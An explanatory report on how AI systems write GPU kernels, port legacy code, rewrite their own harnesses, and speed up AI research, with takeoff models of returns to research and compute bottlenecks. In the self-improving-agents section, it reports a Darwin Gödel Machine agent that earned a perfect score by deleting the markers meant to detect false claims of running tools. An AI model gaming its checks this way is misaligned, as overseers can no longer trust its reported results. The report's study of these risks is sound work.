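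Meta has tested the hardest case, a chip whose code doesn't appear in the text used to train commercial models. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system that writes kernels for Nvidia and AMD chips and for MTIA, Meta's own line. Code for MTIA is private, so Meta's engineers built a knowledge base containing the chip's restrictions, advice on optimisation and sample code. Before the model writes or revises a kernel, the system looks up the relevant parts and adds them to the model's instructions.

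Meta's system solved all 250 KernelBench tasks. Meta also had it write 160 standard PyTorch operations for each of the three makes of chip, and all 480 versions gave correct results. In Meta's products, its kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions, with the largest gain on MTIA. But PyTorch versions are easier to beat than a specialist's kernels, especially for unusual operations that nobody has optimised. Meta estimates that a specialist needs two to eight weeks to optimise a kernel for one platform, while the system needs hours.

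For Meta, having a working kernel may matter more than having the fastest one. Its advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare data before the neural network runs. If even one of these operations has no kernel for the new chip, Meta has to prepare the data on separate servers. In one production model, this added 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay to requests that had to finish in less than 100 milliseconds.

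### Improving on the specialists' attention kernels

Nvidia tested its agent on a harder task, optimising attention for the B200. Specialists had already spent months on this, both in FlashAttention-4 and in Nvidia's own cuDNN library. The agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, worked for seven days without human help. According to *AVO*, it explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions of its kernel.

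The final kernel was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 on the type of attention that language models use. On the type in which every token can depend on every other, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN for long texts and tied with it for short ones. Its highest speed was 1,668 trillion operations a second, 74% of the chip's peak.

Many of the agent's changes were adjustments of the kind specialists make. Each processor block on the B200 has a fixed amount of very fast storage, called registers, which the kernel divides among groups of threads. The agent's measurements showed that one group had too few registers and was moving data to slower memory, while another had more than it needed. The agent shifted a few registers between groups, which made one type of attention 2.1% faster.

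The agent took another 30 minutes to adapt its kernel to grouped-query attention, a common variant in which several attention heads share data. The new version was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN. The gains were much larger on operations that specialists had worked on less. A kernel for a newer alternative to attention ran up to 4.1 times as fast as the expert-written version, and a mixture-of-experts kernel became 1.6 times as fast after one day.

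The agent's seven days of computing on attention built on months of human work. Nvidia supplied the agent with programming guides, the chip's specifications and the source code of FlashAttention-4, so it could study the specialists' solution before trying to improve it. Nvidia tested how much this material mattered on two other kernels, giving the agent 24 hours for each. Without the material, an H100 kernel took 2% longer to run and a B200 kernel took 14% longer. Nvidia did not repeat the attention experiment without the specialists' code, so it is unclear how close the agent could have come on its own.

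Nvidia's system also contains a supervising process that steps in when the agent stops making progress. Removing it had a much larger effect, making the same two kernels 88% and 48% slower. Without it, the agent would fix one compilation error only to cause another, or switch back and forth between a fast but incorrect kernel and a correct but slow one.

Other researchers can run similar experiments with commercial tools. For *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), researchers gave eight copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a B200 each and set them to work on FlashAttention-4. People still chose which cases to optimise, wrote the test procedure, supplied documentation and gave some of the agents a list of techniques to try first.

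### How much of a program the new kernels reach

A faster kernel helps only as much as the program depends on it. Agarwal and colleagues calculate the benefit to the whole program as:

end-to-end gain = Σ sᵢ(1 − 1/σᵢ)

Here sᵢ is operation i's share of the running time, σᵢ is how many times faster its new kernel is, and Σ sums over all the operations. The gain is the share of the total running time saved. This is Amdahl's law for a program whose parts speed up by different amounts.

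Suppose a new kernel runs an operation 1.235 times as fast as the old one. It saves 1 − 1/1.235, or 19%, of the operation's time. The whole program's running time falls by 0.6% if the operation takes up 3% of it, and by 7.6% if the operation takes up 40%. The paper gives 9% for the second case, which doesn't follow from the formula.

The researchers then measured where seven AI programs spent their time on Nvidia's A100. They counted large matrix multiplications, attention and convolutions (the main operation in many image-recognition networks) as already optimal, because specialists had worked on them for years. They called most of the remaining calculations addressable, meaning an AI-written kernel might speed them up. The last column below shows how much faster each program would run if its addressable part took no time.

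| Program | Task | Already optimal | Addressable | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70 billion parameters | Answering | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.10x |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters | Training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 1.19x |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters | Answering | 79.8% | 16.8% | 1.20x |
| Recommender | Training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 1.72x |
| Image recognition | Answering | 36.8% | 46.1% | 1.86x |
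| Image recognition | Training | 29.0% | 55.3% | 2.24x |
| Recommender | Answering | 37.4% | 58.2% | 2.39x |

The realistic gains are much smaller. GPT-5.6 beat PyTorch on 39% of the KernelBench tasks and typically cut their running time by 19%. Applying these rates to the language models gives a total time saving of 0.7% to 1.3%, in line with the researchers' estimate of roughly 1%. Their results table shows higher figures for language models, up to 2.5%, but these use success rates from recommender kernels.

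GPT-5.6 won five of 12 recommender tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.552x, which implies a saving of 8.6% for the recommender. Its best kernel was almost seven times as fast as PyTorch because it combined eight table lookups into one operation. This may help explain why Meta, which runs recommenders at a very large scale, has found AI-written kernels so useful.

Some operations already run as fast as the chip allows, so no programmer can speed them up. Updating the parameters of the 14-billion-parameter model takes 18% of its training time. Each update requires the chip to read and write about 88 billion bytes. That should take about 59 milliseconds at the A100's practical memory speed, and the existing kernel takes 56 milliseconds.

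These measurements are strong evidence against expecting large savings from AI-written kernels on a mature chip, but much weaker evidence about adapting to a new one. Specialists have already made matrix multiplications and attention fast on the A100, whereas nobody has yet done that work for a chip that has just been released. On the H100, the redesigned attention kernel was up to about 2.2 times as fast as the unchanged one. If attention took 30% of a program's running time (an invented share), a speedup of that size would save about 16% of the total. An AI that could do such a redesign as soon as the chip shipped would provide that whole saving, even though the formula would give almost no remaining saving a few years later.

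### Porting a weather model of 260,000 lines

Converting a large program raises problems that writing a single kernel does not. In *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting of a 250,000+ Line Legacy Weather Simulation Code* (2026), Hoshino, Kato and colleagues used Claude Code to move a weather model called CReSS from ordinary processors to an H100. Scientists have been developing CReSS since 1998 and have compared its forecasts with real weather for years. The researchers wanted to keep that reliability, so they converted the existing program instead of having the AI write a new one.

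A simulation of a typhoon from September 2022 used 162 of the program's 387 parallel sections. For each section used, the agent saved the inputs and outputs from a run of the original program and built a small test program around them. It then marked the loops that a compiler should prepare to run on the GPU and checked every number in the new output against the saved output, allowing a relative error of one part in 100,000.

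Five sections each failed this check at a single point. In one, the original program calculated a temperature of 233.16002 kelvin and the GPU calculated 233.16000. The two values fell on opposite sides of a threshold, so only the GPU version applied a correction for latent heat. The developers of CReSS judged all five differences acceptable. The researchers also used the whole converted program to simulate half an hour of weather. The highest and lowest pressure deviations matched the reference values to within one part in 10,000.

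Each step of the simulation took 1.88 seconds on the GPU and 9.51 seconds on a 72-core processor, so the GPU was 5.1 times as fast. The GPU's memory is about eight times as fast as the processor's, and the program's speed depends mostly on memory speed, so the port achieved much of the possible gain. The researchers left out improvements that would have made the sections harder to test separately, such as combining kernels, controlling when data moves between the processor and GPU, and overlapping calculation with communication. They ran the program on only one machine and did not port the 225 sections that the typhoon simulation did not use.

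The port took about 100 hours of supervised sessions on a supercomputer over three months, including failed attempts. Hoshino and colleagues say they would otherwise have planned for months to years of work, but they did not run a comparison without AI.

Building the tests took more than half of the development time. The agent had to record data at more than 2,000 points in the program, so even a 99% success rate would have left about 20 mistakes. Finding a mistake could mean repeating an hour-long simulation. The agent often fixed the first error it saw and started another simulation without looking for similar errors elsewhere.

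The researchers studied this problem in a smaller experiment with 15 sections. When they put the rules only in the agent's first prompt, it finished the job in three of five runs. When they kept the rules in files that it could reread, it finished in all five, but needed one to seven simulations. They then told it to look for similar mistakes before trying again, and the runs that finished needed at most three simulations.

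### Which parts of the work have become cheaper

The weather port gives a rough effort ratio. Suppose creating CReSS took 50 person-years, an invented figure. The 100 supervised hours amount to about 0.05 person-years but exclude planning and analysis. If all six researchers had worked full time for the three months, the total would be 1.5 person-years. The GPU's memory is three doublings faster, so the effort ratio is between about 0.03% and 1% per doubling. A manual port that took three person-years would have a ratio of 2% per doubling.

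Meta's figures suggest that AI saves more labour when the work consists of many similar small tasks. A specialist who takes two to eight weeks per kernel would need 8 to 32 years to write 200 data-preparation kernels for one type of chip. If the AI wrote them and an engineer spent half a day checking each one, the human work would take about five months. A company might not have tried to write them all by hand, in which case the AI makes the new chip usable sooner instead of saving labour.

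In these examples, AI has reduced the work of building a compiler much less than the work of writing kernels. Meta's system mostly writes Triton, so it relies on the compiler that Meta's engineers had already written for MTIA. Somebody also has to document a new chip and decide what counts as a correct result. In the earlier estimates for the invented lab, 20 difficult kernels added at most 14% to the effort ratio, and a compiler for a new make of chip added at most 9%. If AI did nine-tenths of the kernel work, the kernels would add at most 1.4%, while the compiler would still add up to 9%.

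It is less clear whether AI systems can write the hardest kernels from scratch. Nvidia's agent improved the attention kernel on the B200 only after specialists had published a fast version, so its result does not show whether an AI could have produced the first one. If AI systems can do this, labs might have a fast attention kernel within weeks of a chip's release instead of a year or more. Agents also need access to the new chip to time their kernels, so they cannot finish this work before the hardware exists.

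## What it would take for an AI to change itself to use more computing power

An AI that rewrites the kernels it runs on is, in one sense, modifying itself. It could also run more copies of itself, think for longer, rewrite the tools and instructions around the model, or train a larger successor. Depending on the change, self-modification could take anywhere from almost no effort to months of work.

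| Change | Design work | Computation | Waiting time | Scarcest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run more copies or think longer | Almost none | Grows with the number of copies and the length of their reasoning | Very short | Chips |
| Rewrite low-level code | Skilled, but AI systems can do much of it | Enough to time each attempt | Hours to days | Skill, and access to the new chip |
| Rewrite tools and instructions | A little code and many trials | Thousands of dollars or more | Days to weeks | Reliable tests |
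| Train a larger successor | Much of a laboratory's research | Often as much as the laboratory can afford | Months | Chips and time |

### More copies and longer reasoning

Laboratories already run many copies of their own models to do research. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Until June, the agents' total had been below the humans'.

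Adding these agents didn't require redesigning a model, but they use a lot of computation. OpenAI's median researcher by agent use was spending more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile was spending more than $7,000 a day.

OpenAI also described an accidental test of how much hardware sits idle. On 7 August, it restricted where its Astra model could run because early evidence suggested that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers gave other models 17% more chips, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra had been using roughly a quarter of the chips for this type of work, and that most of the freed chips were back in use within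 days. This supports the critics who expect developers to use up any hardware overhang early. An AI that wanted to run more copies of itself at OpenAI would have had to displace other work.

More agents also produce more work that somebody has to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Human code review then became a bottleneck. Anthropic has added an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website.

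### Rewriting the code a model runs on

An AI that rewrites its own kernels can check and time them automatically, so it does not have to judge whether it has become smarter. Anthropic gives each new model a task of this kind, in which it has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

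The speed-ups amount to 1.6 doublings for Claude Opus 4, 5.7 for Mythos Preview and 2 for the human. But the comparison is uneven because the human had a time limit, and nobody has reported what the same person could do in a week. Anthropic also warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up, and says it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Leiserson's matrix program became more than 50,000 times faster because its starting code left so much room.

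Well-tuned training code leaves much less room for speedup. Dao's training program with FlashAttention-2 already ran at 72% of the chips' peak, so a rewrite that did the same amount of arithmetic could make it at most 1.4 times as fast. Mythos Preview's result is therefore better evidence about code that nobody has optimised, such as a program that has just been moved to a new chip, than about code that specialists have tuned for years.

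Adaptation effort also includes keeping a large training system working, which is harder to turn into a fixed task. In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days. One success that a company chose to publish does not show how often such attempts fail. However, Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another Claude model, rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

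If AI does most of this work, time on the new chip replaces skill as the scarcest input. Even so, the evidence that a self-modification takes few resources is stronger for rewriting low-level code than for any other kind except running more copies.

### Programs that rewrite their own tools

A model's results also depend on its harness, the program around it, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The harness is ordinary code, so a model that can write code can rewrite it.

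In *Self-Taught Optimizer*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program, the improver, that prompted a language model for several better versions of a piece of code and returned the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. They scored each new improver by the quality of the solutions it produced for a set of other problems.

The improver got better with GPT-4. GPT-4 rediscovered several standard search methods, including genetic algorithms, which combine and alter the best solutions found so far. In one test, the task was to find true-or-false values that satisfied many logical conditions at once, a problem the researchers had not trained the improver on. The original improver's solutions scored about 21%, and the rewritten one's scored about 75%. On another problem, the gain was less than two points. With the weaker GPT-3.5,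 the rewritten improvers tended to get worse.

The language model and the scoring stayed the same. Many of the changes organised repeated calls to the model, so the improver was learning to use test-time compute better. This is one way an AI can benefit from faster hardware without becoming larger.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a whole coding agent. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

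1. Pick an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Show it records of tasks that it failed, and have it propose a change to its own code.
3. Let it make the change, and check that the new agent can still edit code.
4. Test the new agent on a set of programming tasks and add it to the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for editing files and had learned to write several solutions and choose the best. The system did worse when the researchers always used the original agent to make the changes, and when it could build only on the newest agent. Keeping old agents helped because some changes lowered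 the score at first but led to better agents later.

A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, much of it spent testing agents that turned out to be no better. The underlying language model, the rules for choosing agents and the tests again stayed fixed. Models have since come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench, so the 50% score matters mainly in comparison with the 20% that the same model achieved at the start.

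*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor, also lets the system rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. The system added a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance, and some of these additions helped when the researchers moved it to a different type of task. People still supplied the language model and the tests.

All three projects depend on a reliable score. In one experiment, researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from claiming to have run tools that they had not run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect these false claims. A program that searches for higher scores will sometimes find a fault in the test instead of a better design, and more computing power speeds up the search for both.

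Anthropic met a similar limit when it had several AI agents research a real problem, whether a weak AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents, which designed all their own experiments, reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, and the computation cost about $18,000. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

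*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk about how AI might speed up AI research, argues that many improvements of this kind depend mainly on researchers' ideas, so abundant AI labour could speed them up a lot even without a matching increase in computing power for experiments. The results from the self-rewriting agents partly support this view. The agents produced ideas easily and spent most of their effort finding out which ones worked, which was practical because a programming task takes minutes to check. An AI trying to improve at long scientific projects would need a test that measures this skill, and each trial might take weeks.

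### Why nobody can simply edit a network to be bigger

Chess engines can use more computation by searching deeper, but a neural network has a fixed number of parameters, and training sets them to values that work together. A programmer who adds parameters has no simple way to calculate what their values should be. Random values disrupt the network's calculations. If the new parameters are all zero, the network gives the same answers as before but uses more memory.

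In *Net2Net*, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) showed how to enlarge a network without changing its answers at first. To make a layer wider, they copied some of its neurons, the units that each combine several inputs into one number. Suppose a neuron outputs 3, and the next layer multiplies that by a weight of 0.8 to get 2.4. The neuron and its copy both output 3, so if the programmer splits the weight into 0.5 and 0.3, they contribute 1.5 and 0.9, which still add up to 2.4.

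The split should be unequal, or the copies should differ slightly in some other way. Training changes a neuron's incoming weights in proportion to the weight on its output. Two identical neurons with equal output weights would therefore receive identical changes at every step and never learn to do different things.

A network can also grow deeper without changing its answers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to its input, so a new layer that outputs only zeros passes the data through unchanged.

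In both cases the enlarged network is at first exactly as capable as the small one. It can learn more than the small one, but only through further training, which takes more computation per token because the network is larger.

Growing a network can take less computation than training a new one from scratch. In *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024), Du, Luo and colleagues briefly trained a small model, then stacked several copies of its layers to make a deeper one. A stacked model with 7 billion parameters needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that an ordinary model reached after 300 billion, a saving of 35%. The saving is much less certain for models a hundred times as large.

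The engineering work is comparatively small. Copying the layers takes a few lines of code, though the larger model may no longer fit on the same chips, and someone would then have to divide it differently. The model also needs more training text. To make itself larger, an AI therefore has to do roughly what its developers did, even if it starts from a copy of itself.

### How much of the work on a successor AI does now

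Training a larger model involves choosing and testing changes, preparing text, writing code, fixing failures and deciding which results to trust. Two AI companies have published their own figures on how much of this work their AI systems do, but both have commercial reasons to show fast progress.

Anthropic's automation index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. According to Mint, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

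According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its July 2026 work records, which it sorted into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so a mistake that Claude models share could affect the whole index. The level also describes who carried out a task, not how much the task contributed to the next model.

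OpenAI's measurements suggest that its AI agents still need human help with research. In September, the company said it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and decided whether to scale up a system.

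Choosing what to do next may be the hardest part to automate. Anthropic looked for moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen a poor next step, and asked several models what they would have done. In these 129 cases, a judge that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

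Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* objects that Anthropic did not separate progress due to AI's help from progress due to more computation, more data and human research. More generally, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the existing evidence is insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research, and depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

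### An outside estimate of the speed-up

METR later tried to answer the question Tom's Hardware had raised. It spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, examining test scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training computation and staff numbers. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. In its September system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card's estimate was at least 1.5x.

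METR's figure was higher, partly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

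If that means 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplied that by a further 1.6. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Still, the two numbers can both be right, because by Amdahl's law, an AI that made 41% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged would make the whole 1.6 times as fast.

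According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), other ways of analysing the same test scores give anything from 1.1x to 2.9x, and adding other laboratories' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x. The tests also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, which AI systems improve at most easily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

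Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his summary of the findings, which is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based this statement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, said the model had probably not met the threshold on its own.

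These figures cover all of Anthropic's research, including new algorithms and better training text that would have helped on the old chips too, so they don't isolate the work of adapting to new chips. They do show that AI can already take over a large part of the work on a successor, at a company with plenty of chips and skilled people to direct the AI.

Training would still take time even if AI did all of that work. If the invented lab's fifty engineers spend six months adapting to a doubling of hardware speed, and the lab then trains a new model for 100 days, the process takes a little over nine months. An AI that did the engineering in a weekend would cut this to about three and a half months, nearly all of it spent on training.

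## What the answer does to the speed of takeoff

If AI cuts the time needed to adapt to new hardware from a year to a month, every new chip becomes useful eleven months sooner. In most cases this is a one-time gain and progress then continues at its old rate, though people who argue about takeoff often assume that AI would also improve faster from year to year.

### A constant delay

Suppose hardware speed doubles every 24 months, and engineers always need the same time, d, to adapt their AI to faster hardware. After that, the AI gets the full benefit. If H(t) is the speed of the hardware at time t, the AI's performance is:

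P(t) = H(t − d)

Performance follows the same curve as hardware, d months later, so it doubles every 24 months whether d is one month or twelve. Cutting d from 12 months to 1 makes the AI faster by a factor of:

2^(11/24) = about 1.37

The AI stays 1.37 times as fast as it would have been, but the lead never grows. The hypothetical lab that replaced six months of engineering with a weekend would get a smaller speedup, about 1.19x.

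The gain is larger if hardware grows faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that pace, capacity roughly triples in eleven months. But much of the new capacity presumably comes from more chips of types labs already use, which need little adaptation.

### When adaptation changes the growth rate

Growth slows if the delay keeps getting longer. If d rises by one month every year, the newest hardware that the AI can fully use advances by only eleven months a year, and performance doubles every 26 months instead of 24. For attention kernels, the delay got shorter instead, with specialists getting a fast version running sooner after the release of each new generation of Nvidia chips.

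Growth can also slow if adapting to a generation of chips takes longer than the gap between generations. If a new generation arrives every 24 months and a team needs 30 months for each, performance doubles only every 30 months. The team can avoid this by skipping a generation, or the lab can hire a second team.

The delay matters more if a faster AI speeds up the research that produces the next improvement, because shortening the delay then speeds up every later round. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this feedback loop with a delay τ between an improvement in AI and the extra research productivity it brings. Its ratio R is how much a small improvement raises later productivity, divided by how quickly further progress gets harder. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if R is above 1, and the effect dies out if R is below 1, as in Yudkowsky's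 uranium pile when k is below 1.

The delay has no effect on whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast improvements can build up. When research is otherwise very fast, the effect of a small improvement grows at a rate of:

ln R / τ

If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the effect doubles about every ten months. If the delay is three months, it doubles about every five. Halving the delay therefore doubles the growth rate in a feedback loop, whereas without the loop it would produce only a one-time gain.

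Adaptation effort could enter Burtsev's model as part of the delay. It could also affect what he calls operational closure, the share of a potential gain that survives testing, training and deployment. Even if an AI writes a fast kernel quickly, the kernel contributes nothing to the next model if it fails its correctness checks.

Burtsev's results illustrate how such a loop behaves and are not forecasts. Without feedback, AI takes 72 years to get from the point he marks as human-level on a scale of capability to the point he marks as superintelligence. With the strongest feedback he tried, it takes less than half a year. Nobody has measured the quantities that differ between these two cases.

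### How returns to research determine acceleration

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate while the stock of chips stays fixed. There is therefore no delay from adapting software to new chips, and the outcome depends mainly on how quickly software research gets harder.

Let E be the efficiency of AI software and Q the total research that anyone has ever put into it. A common assumption is that E grows as a power of Q:

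E = Q^r

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. To double E, researchers have to multiply Q by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI does the research, doubling its efficiency also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who finish the work in half the time. Each doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the last:

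2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Length of the fifth doubling if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69x | 1.35x | 100 days |
| 1 | 2x | 1x | 30 days |
| 1.2 | 1.78x | 0.89x | 19 days |
| 3 | 1.26x | 0.63x | 5 days |

Above r = 1, the time per doubling shrinks fast enough that the formula reaches infinite efficiency in a finite time, about nine months for r = 1.2. Real software would reach physical limits first. Below r = 1, progress slows down but can still be fast for a while. At r = 0.7, for example, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

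The formula assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research. The real gain is smaller, because researchers duplicate each other's work and share a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), guess that doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the pace by only 2^0.3, or 1.23. The exponent in the formula then shrinks to 0.3 × (1/r − 1). At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last instead of 0.89 times, and at r = 0.7 it takes 1.09 times as long instead of 1.35. Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, but it speeds up or slows down much less with each doubling.

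### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from history by comparing how often software efficiency doubled with how much research went into it. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Most came from Epoch AI, which estimated the amount of research in image recognition from the number of researchers in the field.

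| Field | Epoch's central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson relied most on image recognition, where r ranged from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th. They also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, which they said readers should take with "an especially large grain of salt."

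These figures have several weaknesses. A count of researchers does not reflect changes in their skill. The image-recognition data measure the compute needed to train a model, while the argument about running more AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run a model. Most importantly, researchers had more hardware every year, and some of the progress credited to them may have come from the larger experiments that hardware allowed.

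Eth and Davidson first raised their estimate to between 1 and 4, to include improvements made after the main training run and entirely new abilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power would not grow during an explosion with fixed hardware. That range includes both accelerating and slowing progress.

Davidson and Houlden made similar corrections one at a time:

| Reason for the change | Estimate of r |
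|---|---|
| Starting point: Epoch's figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Better prompting, tools and fine-tuning add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger machines arrive for which to invent new methods | 1.7 |
| Software research gets harder by 2030 | 1.2 |

The reduction from 3 to 1.7 is relevant to adaptation because it allows for the possibility that each larger machine gave researchers a new set of easy discoveries, as the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs might suggest. Davidson and Houlden based the size of the reduction on two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch measured a doubling in efficiency every nine months, while OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed, measured one every 16 months. Without this reduction, the same procedure would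 give a final estimate of about 2.1 instead of 1.2.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests why the correction might be too large. Researchers may have found methods that suit large machines because they expected to get them. An AI working with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for methods that make better use of them, as university laboratories with small budgets already do.

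Past research also included work on adapting AI systems to new hardware. If Patel and Han are right that much work on model design removed obstacles to larger training runs, some of the people in these counts were doing that work. An AI with fixed hardware could skip it and put all its effort into efficiency, so historical data might understate r. Nobody seems to have separated the two kinds of effort.

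More recent estimates are similar. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Ho and Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. These also come from historical data, so they do not settle what would happen if hardware stopped growing.

### The compute bottleneck

Even a high r might not produce an explosion, because AI researchers have to run experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce released models.

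Economists describe inputs that can only partly replace each other with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

Y = (0.5 K^ρ + 0.5 L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power for experiments and L is research labour, all measured relative to today. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), and a low value means that one input is a poor replacement for the other. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. If K stays at 1, the formula becomes:

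Y = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/L)

Ten times as much labour makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and unlimited labour makes it only twice as fast. This is Amdahl's law with p = 0.5, as if half of all research time went on experiments that more labour could not shorten.

The ceiling rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1:

| ρ | Elasticity | Fastest possible progress with today's computing power |
|---|---|---|
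| −1 | 0.5 | 2x |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32x |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024x |
| 0 | 1 | No limit |

Epoch AI pointed out that one study of American factories found an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital, and argued that a bottleneck of that strength in AI research would end an explosion before efficiency improved tenfold.

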